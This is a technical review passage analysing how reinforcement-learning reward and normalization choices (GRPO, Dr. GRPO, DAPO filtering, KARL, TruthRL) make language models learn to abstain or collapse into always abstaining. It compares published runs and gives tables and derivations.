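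Wei and colleagues tested the same models on three other sets of questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, Qwen abstained 91 percent of the time when answering from memory. With a penalty of 1, it should abstain on nearly all of these questions, because before training it got only 8 percent right and 77 percent wrong. The high abstention rate therefore doesn't by itself indicate a collapse.

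Supervised alternatives did worse. R-Tuning, for instance, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" on questions it failed in all 256 attempts. From memory, the Qwen model trained this way abstained about as often on CRAG as the TruthRL model (64 percent), but got only 14.5 percent right and 21.9 percent wrong.

On CRAG, TruthRL also reduced the error rate of a larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 26.4 to 17.3 percent, while its share of correct answers barely changed (58.5 to 57.9 percent).

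Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using the Llama model with web pages. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention *a*, the equivalent penalty for a wrong answer on the usual scale is (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*).

| Abstention reward | Equivalent penalty λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
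| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Another variant gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, and −1 for any other response to them. Its error rate was 21.9 percent, slightly worse than the 19.4 percent under the plain ternary reward. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

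### Which questions did the models skip?

Under the ternary reward, abstentions became rarer during training in groups that contained both an abstention and a correct answer. But Wei and colleagues found that abstentions became more common in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions.

If the models had become more likely to abstain on every question, the share of abstentions would have risen both in groups without a correct answer and in groups with one. Suppose every question has a success rate of 0.5 and the abstention rate rises from 10 to 50 percent on all of them. With groups of eight, the average share of abstentions then rises from 23 to 65 percent in groups without a correct answer and from 17 to 48 percent in groups with one. So the split is good evidence that the models were learning to treat questions differently.

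A falling share of abstentions in groups that contain a correct answer is weaker evidence that abstention fell on any particular question. When a model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the rewards are equal and the question drops out of both sets of groups. The groups with a correct answer then come increasingly from questions the model rarely skips, which lowers their share of abstentions even if the model abstains on those questions as often as before. Che and colleagues avoided this problem in their collapse experiments by following a fixed set of 500 questions.

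The CRAG results allow a rough estimate of how often the skipped answers would have been correct. With web pages, the Llama model trained on the ternary reward gave 3.7 points fewer correct answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones than the model trained on the binary reward. If the two models would have been equally accurate on the same questions, about 16 percent of the extra questions the ternary model skipped would have been answered correctly. The same estimate for the other three pairs of runs ranges from 9 to 16 percent. All of these are far below the threshold of 50 percent, so most of the added abstention was justified.

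Wei and colleagues also looked at a subset of CRAG on which almost no method gave correct answers. The Llama model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5 percent of these questions and got the other 15.5 percent wrong. Selecting questions that a model fails raises its abstention rate, but this model abstained on only 55 percent of all the CRAG questions it didn't answer correctly. It therefore seems to detect that the hardest questions are hard.

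Abstention didn't spread to easier material either. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model's abstention rate rose from 0.7 to 2.7 percent, and its share of correct answers rose from 83.0 to 84.6 percent. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training the same base model on one dataset made it skip many multiple-choice questions it could have answered.

### Why a penalty of 1 isn't enough

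Che and colleagues argue that these results don't contradict their theory of collapse. They point out that TruthRL and TIAR, a related method, both use a penalty of 1, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the effective penalty. They add that curated questions, or questions with retrieved documents, may be easy enough that answering earns more reward on average than abstaining. And average reward can rise during a collapse as well as through learning. They didn't repeat either set of runs, so they are inferring this explanation from their theory, but some of it can be checked against the published numbers.

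A hidden collapse is easy to rule out for the reported TruthRL models, since Wei and colleagues report how many questions they answer.

The size of the penalty doesn't explain why some runs avoided total abstention. Gao and colleagues saw total abstention with a penalty of 1 and the same advantage formula, but the TruthRL run with an abstention reward of +0.5, equivalent to a penalty of 3, still answered two thirds of the questions. Under that reward, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if more than 75 percent of answers are right. The untrained model was right on 53 percent of the questions it answered, and the model trained on the binary reward was right on 60 percent, so answering everything would have scored lower than abstaining.

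Dividing by the standard deviation may have kept the model in this run from abstaining on everything. With the division, the shared push can favor answering despite the penalty if the model nearly always succeeds on more than half of the questions and nearly always fails on the rest. This could explain why tripling the penalty added only ten points of abstention. Testing this explanation would require the success rate on each question, which Wei and colleagues don't report.

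### Does answering pay on average?

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering everything earns more reward than abstaining on everything if more than half of the answers are right. When the untrained models could read web pages, they were right on 53 percent (Llama) and 56 percent (Qwen) of the CRAG questions they chose to answer. When they answered from memory, they were right on 47 and 39 percent. The models trained with the binary reward answer almost everything, so their success rates after training cover almost the whole test. These were 60 percent (Llama) and 54 percent (Qwen) with web pages, and 43 and 35 percent from memory.

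Che and colleagues' suggestion thus fits the runs with web pages. It doesn't fit the runs from memory, assuming those models also trained without documents. In those runs, answering every question would have lost points both before and after training, yet the models still answered 55 and 34 percent of the questions. But the theory also requires a bounded signal shared by all questions, and a model that reasons before it decides may have a richer signal. Nobody has measured this in TruthRL.

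One TruthRL run did collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model got 3.6 percent of the questions wrong, none right, and abstained on the rest. They attribute this to the finer judgments of a language model, which can recognize a correct answer in different wording. A more specific explanation is that the rule-based checker may have rejected enough correct answers to make the average reward for answering lower than the reward for abstaining. That happens when the success rate falls below one half, and the untrained model's rate of 53 percent would do so if the checker rejected just 6 percent of its correct answers. The paper doesn't report how many the rule-based checker rejected. Because only the checker changed, this is the closest TruthRL comes to a controlled comparison.

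Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used GRPO to train two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions with four options each, to which they added "I Don't Know". Before training, the models abstained about equally often, on 6.6 and 7.3 percent of the questions. But Granite got only 48 percent of its answers right, while Qwen got 71 percent. The break-even penalty was therefore 0.92 for Granite and 2.4 for Qwen. After training, they abstained as follows.

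| Abstention reward | Equivalent penalty λ | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 1.86 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumps between penalties of 0.6 and 1, where its break-even point lies. Qwen never reaches its break-even point and never ends up abstaining on everything. The zeros in the first row make sense too, because the threshold there is 0.25 and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

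Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards for abstaining work better with larger models. But they compared only two models, from different families, and the difference in success rates explains the results just as well. A gap of 62 points is too large to be noise, but a gap of ten points may be, because the test sets had only about 100 questions.

The Granite model that abstained on 78 percent of the questions got 15 percent right and 6 percent wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scored higher than the Granite models trained with less credit for abstaining, which were wrong about as often as they were right. But it also lost two thirds of its correct answers.

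Bottman and Oblomkov changed the success rate while keeping the reward fixed. On the harder logic problems, where none of their three earlier runs had recovered, they first trained the starting model with a reward given only for verified answers. This raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, above the break-even rate of 0.72. Under the original reward, all three runs from this improved model kept attempting at least 67 percent of the problems. The extra training had also settled the model's behavior on the other half of the task, so the higher success rate may not fully explain this result.

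### Rising accuracy and short runs

The TruthRL models could also have avoided collapse because they improved during training. With web pages, the binary reward raised Llama's correct answers by 11.5 points, and the model trained on the ternary reward kept most of that gain. When the models answered from memory, the binary reward added only 2.7 points for Llama and 4.7 for Qwen, which left both correct on well under half of the questions. Improvement may have helped the runs with web pages, but it can't have made answering everything score better than abstaining in the runs without them. Wei and colleagues ran no control, such as Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery reward, that would show how much the improvement mattered.

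A collapse too slow to show up is harder to rule out. The small models of Che and colleagues stopped answering within ten steps, but they lost about 2 points per answer on average. Llama, answering from memory, loses an average of only 0.05 to 0.14 points per answer, depending on whether its success rate is taken from before or after training. With mean-centred advantages, its drift toward abstaining would be roughly 14 to 40 times weaker at the same answer rate. TruthRL's standardized advantages would change that ratio, so it is only a rough guide. The falling share of abstentions in groups with correct answers suggests that the runs weren't heading for collapse.

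The TruthRL training details give a batch size of 64 but not the group size or the number of reinforcement-learning steps. Wei and colleagues searched over batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of passes through the data for the best performance. They don't say whether any rejected settings led to collapse, so the published runs may make the method look more stable than it is.

Jha and colleagues stopped their runs after at most 500 steps, so Granite's 78 percent could be a stable result, a collapse in progress or the start of a recovery.

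### How often the model abstains at the start

Granite and Qwen started with nearly equal abstention rates on the medical questions, so those rates can't explain the difference between the models there. Starting rates matter more when they are close to zero. On MATH, the set of competition problems, Granite initially abstained on 0.03 percent of the questions. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never abstained, although 34 percent of its answers were wrong.

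Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite with R-Tuning, labelling the questions it had got wrong with "I don't know", before applying the same reward. This time it abstained on 81 percent of the MATH questions and got only 8.6 percent right. The fine-tuning probably also made it worse at mathematics. Even with an abstention reward of −0.95, which penalizes abstaining almost as much as an error, it was right on only 27 percent of the questions it answered. With an abstention reward of −0.25, answering earns more than abstaining only if accuracy is above 37.5 percent, so answering everything would have earned less than abstaining.

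The effect of R-Tuning was inconsistent, however. On the medical questions, with an abstention reward of 0, the Granite model abstained 7 percent of the time when it started from R-Tuning and 78 percent when it didn't. R-Tuning teaches a model to abstain, so it should have raised the rate. These were single runs, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal.

### Rewards that depend on the question

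*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) avoids the problem by labeling each math question in its training data as answerable or unanswerable. About 70 percent are answerable, and the other 30 percent lack essential information. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. On an unanswerable one, abstaining earns 0.3, with another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing, and any other response earns 0.

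Always abstaining would earn between −0.61 and −0.40 per question on this mixture, while always answering would earn at least 0, however weak the model is. In any group that contains both answers and abstentions, the rewards also favor answering if the problem is answerable and abstaining if it isn't, so dividing by the standard deviation can't reverse the average update on a question.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained on 18.8 percent of the answerable test questions and 9.4 percent of the unanswerable ones. After supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, it abstained on 20.4 percent of the answerable questions and 68.1 percent of the unanswerable ones, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8 to 57.2 percent. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the reinforcement learning, the model almost never abstained on either kind.

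They also varied the penalty for abstaining on an answerable problem:

| Reward for a false abstention | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Removing the penalty made the model too cautious, but it still answered most of the answerable questions.

This reward leads to a different policy from Chow's rule. If the model can't tell whether a problem is answerable, let u be the chance that it isn't. If the model's success rate on answerable problems is 0.6 and it can always explain what is missing, answering earns 0.6(1 − u) on average and abstaining earns u − (1 − u). Abstaining is better only when u is above about 0.62. On a problem that is certainly answerable but far too hard, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so the model learns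 to guess. The method therefore works better for questions with missing information than for gaps in the model's knowledge.

### The runs side by side

The percentages in the data column are success rates before training, mostly on the questions the model chose to answer. For runs with a nonzero abstention reward, the table lists the equivalent penalty for an abstention reward of zero.

| Run | λ | Advantage | Data | Outcome |
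|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B | 1 | Standardized | CRAG with web pages, 53% | 24% abstentions |
| Same, higher abstention reward | 3 | Standardized | Same | 34% abstentions |
| Same, rule-based checker | 1 | Standardized | Same | Collapse |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 1 | Standardized | CRAG from memory, 39% | 66% abstentions |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen 4B | 1 | GRPO, division not specified | MedMCQA, 71% | 16% abstentions |
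| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B | 1 | GRPO, division not specified | MedMCQA, 48% | 78% abstentions |
| Same, higher abstention reward | 1.86 | GRPO, division not specified | Same | Collapse |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen 3B | None; reward depends on label | Standardized | 70% answerable math problems, 60% | Abstains on 20% of answerable questions, 68% of unanswerable |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 8B | 1 | Standardized | NaturalQuestions, 41% | 54% abstentions; collapse in another run |
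| Che and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B | 4.5 | RLOO | Mostly hard trivia, about 46% | Collapse |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, Qwen 1.5B | 9.38 | Mean-centred | GSM8K, 70% | Collapse |

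## Does changing the normalization or filtering the groups solve the problem?

Dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold for answering, so removing the division corrects the threshold. The model can still collapse into not answering at all, because the division doesn't cause that collapse.

Dr. GRPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the group's standard deviation, follow Chow's rule within each question. But the models that Che and colleagues trained with RLOO stopped answering easy questions, and Bottman and Oblomkov's models also collapsed without the division.

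Removing the division can even make a collapse more likely. In the earlier training set with a penalty of 4, the model always gets the same 70 percent of the questions right. For groups with four answers and four abstentions, the average push toward answering is +1.6 with the division and −1.0 without it. Without the division, the shared part of the update therefore pushes the model toward abstaining, even on questions it knows.

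At the same learning rate, removing the division by the standard deviation makes the last answers disappear more slowly when the penalty is 1, but faster when it is 4. They disappear faster with a penalty of 4 because a single wrong answer among seven abstentions then has an advantage of −3.5 instead of −2.65.

### What the division does for easy and hard questions

The purpose of dividing by the standard deviation is easiest to see with binary rewards. If k of a group's G responses are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Each response has a gradient, the direction to move the parameters to make that response more probable. Let s₊ be the average gradient of the correct responses and s₋ the average gradient of the wrong ones.

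If one weights each gradient by its mean-centred advantage and averages over the group, the result is

(k(G − k)/G²) × (s₊ − s₋) = σ² × (s₊ − s₋).

When GRPO divides by the group standard deviation σ, the resulting update is σ × (s₊ − s₋), which Bay and Yearick call the group-standard-deviation identity. The update's length is therefore σ times the length of the difference between the two gradients, s₊ and s₋. Without the division, it is σ² times that length.

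Removing the division by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups less weight relative to evenly split ones, because a group's weight then scales with the square of its standard deviation. A group with one correct answer in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, and the squares are 0.11 and 0.25. Lopsided groups come mostly from very easy and very hard questions.

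The table gives the average update for groups of eight, as a percentage of the update on a question with a 50 percent success rate. These values follow from the identity if the difference between the gradients has the same size on every question.

| Success rate | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, resampling each question until its rewards differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% or 80% | 73 | 64 | 87 |
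| 5% or 95% | 25 | 19 | 75 |

The last column matches how Bay and Yearick simulate DAPO. DAPO itself replaces a discarded group with one from another question, which leaves the questions' relative weights the same as in GRPO. A hard question yields a usable group less often, and this exactly offsets the larger average update from the groups that pass the filter.

In very large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p for each question, where p is the success rate, while Dr. GRPO maximizes p. Under GRPO, a small gain in p therefore counts more than twice as much when p is 5 percent as when it is 50 percent. But according to Bay and Yearick, a group of eight produces only 93 percent of the large-group update when p is 50 percent, and 54 percent of it when p is 5 percent. Reaching 95 percent of that update takes 11 responses when p is 50 percent and 69 when p is 5 percent.

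They applied these formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. Problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent would receive 13.9 percent of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 percent under GRPO with very large groups. The share for problems with success rates between 40 and 60 percent would fall from 22.8 percent under Dr. GRPO to 17.5 percent under GRPO with very large groups.

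In a simulation with 6,000 problems and groups of eight, the difference was smaller but still affected learning. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Resampling was fastest per step but needed 3.5 times as many responses. Each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model would generalize.

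The ternary reward complicates the identity because a group can contain three contrasts. If a group has c correct answers, w wrong answers and a abstentions, the mean-centred update weights them as follows, leaving out a common factor of 1/G²:

- correct over wrong: (1 + λ) × cw
- correct over abstaining: ca
- abstaining over wrong: λ × aw

Dividing by σ scales the advantages of correct, abstaining and wrong answers within a group by the same factor. But σ is large mainly in groups that contain penalized wrong answers, so the division shrinks the updates from those groups.

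### The cost of removing it

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the removal on a task without abstention, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. Each response earned 0 or 1 for following the required format and between −3 and +3 for the correctness of its calls, and GRPO used the sum as the reward. Training lasted 100 steps with four responses per question. The figures are averages over five runs.

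| Training | Correct format | Tool-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 30.2% |
| GRPO without the division | 0% | 29.3% |
| GDPO | 80.7% | 32.8% |

Without the division, the correctness reward rose higher during training than under standard GRPO, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training unstable. The different scales of the two rewards might also explain the failure. When the responses in a group differ only in format, the division enlarges that one-point difference to the usual size. Without it, the difference stays small compared with the correctness reward's six-point range. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

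A ternary reward with a large penalty has a similar imbalance. With a penalty of 4, an abstention earns one point less than a correct answer but four points more than a wrong one. Without the division, a learning rate low enough to keep the large updates stable also slows learning from the small ones. So a developer who removes the division should probably retune the learning rate whenever the penalty changes.

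### Normalizing correct and wrong answers separately

GDPO keeps the division but standardizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then standardizes the sums over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues motivate this with groups of two responses and two binary rewards. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for earning both. GRPO loses this distinction for the same reason it loses the penalty λ in groups with only two reward levels.

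A trainer could split the ternary reward into two parts and standardize each separately, even though correct, abstaining and wrong are mutually exclusive outcomes. One part gives 1 for a correct answer, the other gives −λ for a wrong one, and an abstention earns 0 on both.

Whether this helps depends on where the penalty enters. If λ is part of the reward before standardization, it cancels, and correct and wrong answers count equally. The threshold is then 1/2 for any penalty. GDPO also allows weights after standardization, and a penalty placed there survives. If a single response in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, its expected advantage becomes

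√(G − 1) × (q − λ(1 − q)),

which is positive exactly when q exceeds t*. Standard GRPO has 2q − 1 in place of the second factor.

More generally, a group with a abstentions, c correct answers and w wrong answers pushes toward answering by

a × [√(c/(G − c)) − λ√(w/(G − w))].

For groups of eight and a penalty of 4, averaging this over all groups puts the threshold at the intended 0.80 when either answers or abstentions are rare. The threshold rises to about 0.84 when the model answers half the time. Under standard GRPO, it ranges from 0.50 to about 0.70, so separate standardization would be a large improvement, though it would err slightly toward abstaining.

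These are calculations from the formula, not results of training. Liu and colleagues tested tool calling, mathematics and coding, and did not reward abstaining in any of them.

This change would not prevent a collapse either, because restoring the penalty restores both the threshold and the shared pressure to abstain. In the earlier example, where the model always knows the same 70 percent of the questions, groups with four answers would have an average push of −2.0.

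A mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a further reason for caution. They rewarded correct answers and responses shorter than 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness initially fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. In a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit.

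Avoiding errors is likewise the easy part of the ternary reward, since a model can avoid every error by always abstaining. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only to correct responses. That fix doesn't work for the ternary reward, because rewarding the absence of an error only when the answer is correct would give abstentions no credit.

### Normalizing over the whole batch

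Another option is to subtract each group's mean but divide by a standard deviation calculated over many groups. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, attribute this procedure to the REINFORCE++ algorithm. Their own version leaves zero-variance groups out of the calculation.

Suppose a batch contains two groups of eight, each with one answer and seven abstentions. One answer is correct, the other is wrong, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4. Standard GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and the wrong answer −2.65. If both groups' mean-centered rewards are instead divided by their common standard deviation of 0.96, the advantages are +0.91 and −3.63, so the wrong answer counts four times as much as the correct one.

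Because every group in the batch has the same divisor, the average update has nearly the same direction as it would without division. A small error remains because a batch with unusually large penalties also has a larger divisor, but this error shrinks as batches grow. The penalty cancels completely only when a single response in the whole batch gives an answer. With 64 questions and eight responses each, this starts to matter at an answer rate near 1/512, compared with about 1/8 for standard GRPO.

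Late in a collapse, including the zero-variance groups in the calculation makes the divisor shrink as abstentions take over, which enlarges the remaining updates. When answering loses points on average, these larger updates remove the last answers faster. Excluding the zero-variance groups keeps the divisor roughly steady. Either way, the shared push still favors abstaining whenever it would without the division. So batch normalization largely repairs the threshold and keeps the updates on a stable scale, but it doesn't remove the cause of collapse.

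Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell in their small models when they set up the batch normalization incorrectly. They used a binary reward, so their results don't show how this mistake affects a threshold for abstaining.

Subtracting the group mean can change what the model learns if one response's reward depends on the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the average update then also favors responses that lower the rewards of the rest of the group. The ordinary ternary reward avoids this because each response's score depends on that response alone. The KARL reward has this effect because it credits an abstention only when the group contains no correct answer. In a group of eight, if one correct answer lowers the rewards of four abstentions by a point each, the group's mean falls by half a point and the correct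 answer's advantage rises by the same amount, which encourages answering.

### Discarding groups with equal rewards

DAPO's filter addresses a different problem, the all-abstention groups that come to dominate during a collapse. Replacing them with informative groups might seem to let the model recover.

Che and colleagues prove that filtering out groups whose rewards are all the same doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the average update per response unchanged. Let P be the probability that a group's rewards differ, and let u be the average update from such a group. Without the filter, a group of G responses produces an average update of Pu, since groups with identical rewards produce no update. With the filter, the trainer has to sample 1/P groups on average to find one whose rewards differ, so it generates G/P responses for an average update of u. The average update per response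 is Pu/G in both cases.

Filtering for informative groups does not change whether the evidence favors answering or abstaining, because the selected groups contain the same mix of evidence for and against answering as before. This holds for any penalty, success rate and mixture of questions, with or without division by the standard deviation.

At an answer rate of 0.1 percent, for example, the filter has to go through about 125 groups of eight, or 1,000 responses, to find one group that contains an answer. In an exact calculation by Che and colleagues, the answer rate after 10,000 responses was the same to six significant figures with and without the filter.

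With GRPO's division, once answers are rare, the average loss after t training steps shrinks like 1/t without the filter and exponentially with it, because each filtered step uses many more responses. A developer who plots the runs against training steps would conclude that the filter speeds up the collapse, but the curves would coincide if plotted against the number of generated responses.

This equivalence does not hold for the KL penalty. The optimizer applies the penalty once per step, and the filtered version takes fewer steps for the same number of responses. At an answer rate of 0.1 percent and a group size of eight, filtering makes the penalty's effect per response 125 times weaker. DAPO drops the KL penalty, so this matters only for trainers that use both the filter and the penalty.

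Che and colleagues also analyzed such a combination for a single question with a success rate of 0.3. A strong enough KL penalty would stop the answer rate from falling below about 1/G. For groups of eight, β would have to exceed 0.259, but they consider only values up to 0.01 realistic. Below the critical value, the penalty doesn't stop the fall at all.

The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it concerns average updates, and Che and colleagues couldn't check it on a language model. In their test with TriviaQA and PopQA questions, the model's answer probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the filter used up its sampling budget at the first step. A real run would also stall once usable groups became too rare to fill a batch within the budget. The proof also doesn't cover DAPO's changes to clipping and token weighting.

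### Filtering on accuracy instead of reward

The result also doesn't apply to filters that discard groups with unequal rewards. With a ternary reward, DAPO's original accuracy rule is such a filter because it discards every group without a correct answer, including groups that mix abstentions and wrong answers.

The consequences are easy to calculate for mean-centred advantages. A wrong answer now counts against answering only if the group also contains a correct answer. Averaged over all groups, the filter therefore replaces the penalty λ with

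λ × [1 − (1 − hq)ᴳ⁻²].

The bracket is the probability that at least one of G − 2 other responses is correct. It approaches zero as answers become rare, so the penalty fades and the remaining push favors answering. For groups of eight and a penalty of 4, each question considered separately would settle at these answer rates:

| Success rate | Answer rate, no filter or reward filter | Answer rate, accuracy filter |
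|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls toward 0 | no update |
| 0.3 | falls toward 0 | settles near 0.06 |
| 0.6 | falls toward 0 | settles near 0.13 |
| 0.7 | falls toward 0 | settles near 0.19 |
| 0.85 | rises toward 1 | rises toward 1 |

In the middle rows, the model would still abstain on all three questions under greedy decoding, as it should. During training, it would keep sampling some answers, which could reveal an improvement in its success rate.

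The problem is in the first row, where the trainer would discard every group from a question the model can't answer, so the model would never learn from that question to abstain on it. Developers most want the ternary reward for these questions. An accuracy filter might therefore guard against collapse but leave many made-up answers in place. These calculations ignore the part of the update that questions share, and testing the trade-off would require a training run.

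### Learning from groups with equal rewards

Some methods try to extract an update from zero-variance groups instead of discarding them. Such groups can be common even without abstention. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. Rewards were equal in 58.8 percent of its 16,882 steps, and the share rose during training. Larger groups make equal rewards less common but do not eliminate them. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would have equal rewards, compared with 17 percent of groups of 64. For 11 percent of the problems, all 64 recorded attempts had the same outcome.

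With a binary reward, such a group still contains some information, because its responses are either all right or all wrong. EP-GRPO uses the sign of the raw reward to set the update's direction, and uses how far each token's probability has moved from the reference model to set its size. Yu and colleagues describe another method, RL-ZVP, as building nonzero advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token.

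It is harder to say how training should use an all-abstention group, because the group doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly. A reward of 0 has no sign, so a rule like EP-GRPO's would not determine whether to make abstaining more or less likely. If the developer shifted the scale so that a wrong answer earned 0 and an abstention earned t*, the same rule would treat eight abstentions as eight successes and make abstaining even more likely. Adding a constant to all the rewards makes no difference in ordinary GRPO, but it would change what the model learns under this rule.

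Bay and Yearick also mention comparing each reward with a fixed number and using only the sign of the difference. If that number is 0, correct answers get +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, whatever the penalty. The effective penalty is then 1 at every answer rate, and all-abstention groups still produce no update.

Subtracting a fixed number without taking the sign would preserve the penalty. Groups of abstentions would then produce updates whenever the number isn't 0, but changes in the other groups' updates would cancel these out on average. The average push toward answering would be the same as with RLOO, apart from a constant factor.

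All-wrong groups are more promising. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer is usually desirable, and this is possible even if the model never samples an abstention. But the lost probability goes to all other responses, mostly to those that were already likely. If abstaining is very rare, most of that probability will go to other wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues change the prompt instead. When a small model gets a question right less than half the time, their method, ZPPO, prompts it again in two ways. One prompt includes a correct answer from a 27-billion-parameter teacher model and a wrong answer from the small model, without labeling which is which. The other lists the small model's wrong answers and labels them as wrong. ZPPO then also trains the small model on its new responses to these prompts.

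On 16 benchmarks of questions about images, a 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0 before training and 50.3 after ZPPO. GRPO with the same repetition of hard questions reached 45.5. Extra information in the prompt can therefore help a model learn from questions on which all its ordinary attempts fail. However, the training used a binary reward, and both prompts need at least one wrong answer from the small model, so neither can be built when all eight attempts are abstentions.

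An adapted version would have to get answers from a model that has stopped answering. Che and colleagues' collapsed models still got the easy questions right when forced to answer, so requiring answers to some questions during training would have provided evidence that the reward filter could not provide.

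## Which changes to the credit for abstaining have been tried?

The repairs in the previous section change how GRPO turns rewards into updates, but keep the reward for abstaining the same across questions and throughout training. Several other methods vary that reward. Some raise it on questions the model seems unable to answer, and others change it as the model improves. Che and colleagues note that several papers on trained abstention report abstention traps and vanishing gradients as engineering obstacles, and say their own theory predicts both.

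With standardized advantages, raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 has no effect in a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. A method can avoid this by changing the order of the rewards, adjusting the advantages after the division, or skipping the division.

### KARL: credit that depends on the group

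Gao and colleagues designed KARL after their pilot runs with a fixed ternary reward ended in abstention. KARL's reward changes the order.

1. It samples a group of G responses and checks whether any of them is correct.
2. If at least one is correct, it treats the question as solvable. A correct answer earns +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
3. If none is correct, it treats the question as unknown. An abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1.
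4. It standardizes the rewards within the group as usual.

The effective penalty of this reward moves during training. With mean-centred advantages, the expected push toward answering is

2(G − 1) × h(1 − h) × [q − (1 − q)(1 − hq)ᴳ⁻²].

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the formula for the ternary reward with (1 − hq)ᴳ⁻² in place of λ. A wrong answer makes an abstention in the same group look better only if none of the other G − 2 responses is correct, which has probability (1 − hq)ᴳ⁻².

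The effective penalty is close to 1 when the model rarely answers and falls as correct answers become common. In groups of eight, the threshold for answering is 0.5 when answers are rare and about 0.20 when abstentions are rare. Dividing by the standard deviation, as KARL does, raises the second threshold only to 0.22. These figures are calculated from the reward, not measured in training.

When the threshold moves, the outcome of training depends on how often the model answers at the start. With mean-centred advantages and a success rate of 0.3, a model that answers more than 44 percent of the time moves toward always answering, while one that answers less often moves toward always abstaining. It therefore helps to raise the answer rate first, as KARL does by training in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use the binary reward, under which a group with only wrong answers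 and abstentions produces no update. The other half use the KARL reward, so that abstaining doesn't disappear. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward, which turns many of the remaining wrong answers into abstentions.

The table compares a model trained with KARL to one trained with a fixed ternary reward (λ = 1). Both were trained only on NaturalQuestions. The last two columns give correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the score under a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

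| Model and test | Ternary: correct / wrong | KARL: correct / wrong | Score, ternary | Score, KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, NaturalQuestions | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 55.1 | 59.3 |
| Llama 8B, BioASQ (biomedical) | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 35.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 8B, ARC-Challenge | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 | 61.9 | 69.1 |
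| Qwen 7B, NaturalQuestions | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | 39.2 / 8.6 | 51.7 / 17.4 | 30.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen 7B, BioASQ | 25.2 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 21.8 | 18.2 | 21.2 |
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge | 83.6 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 | 75.4 | 76.7 |

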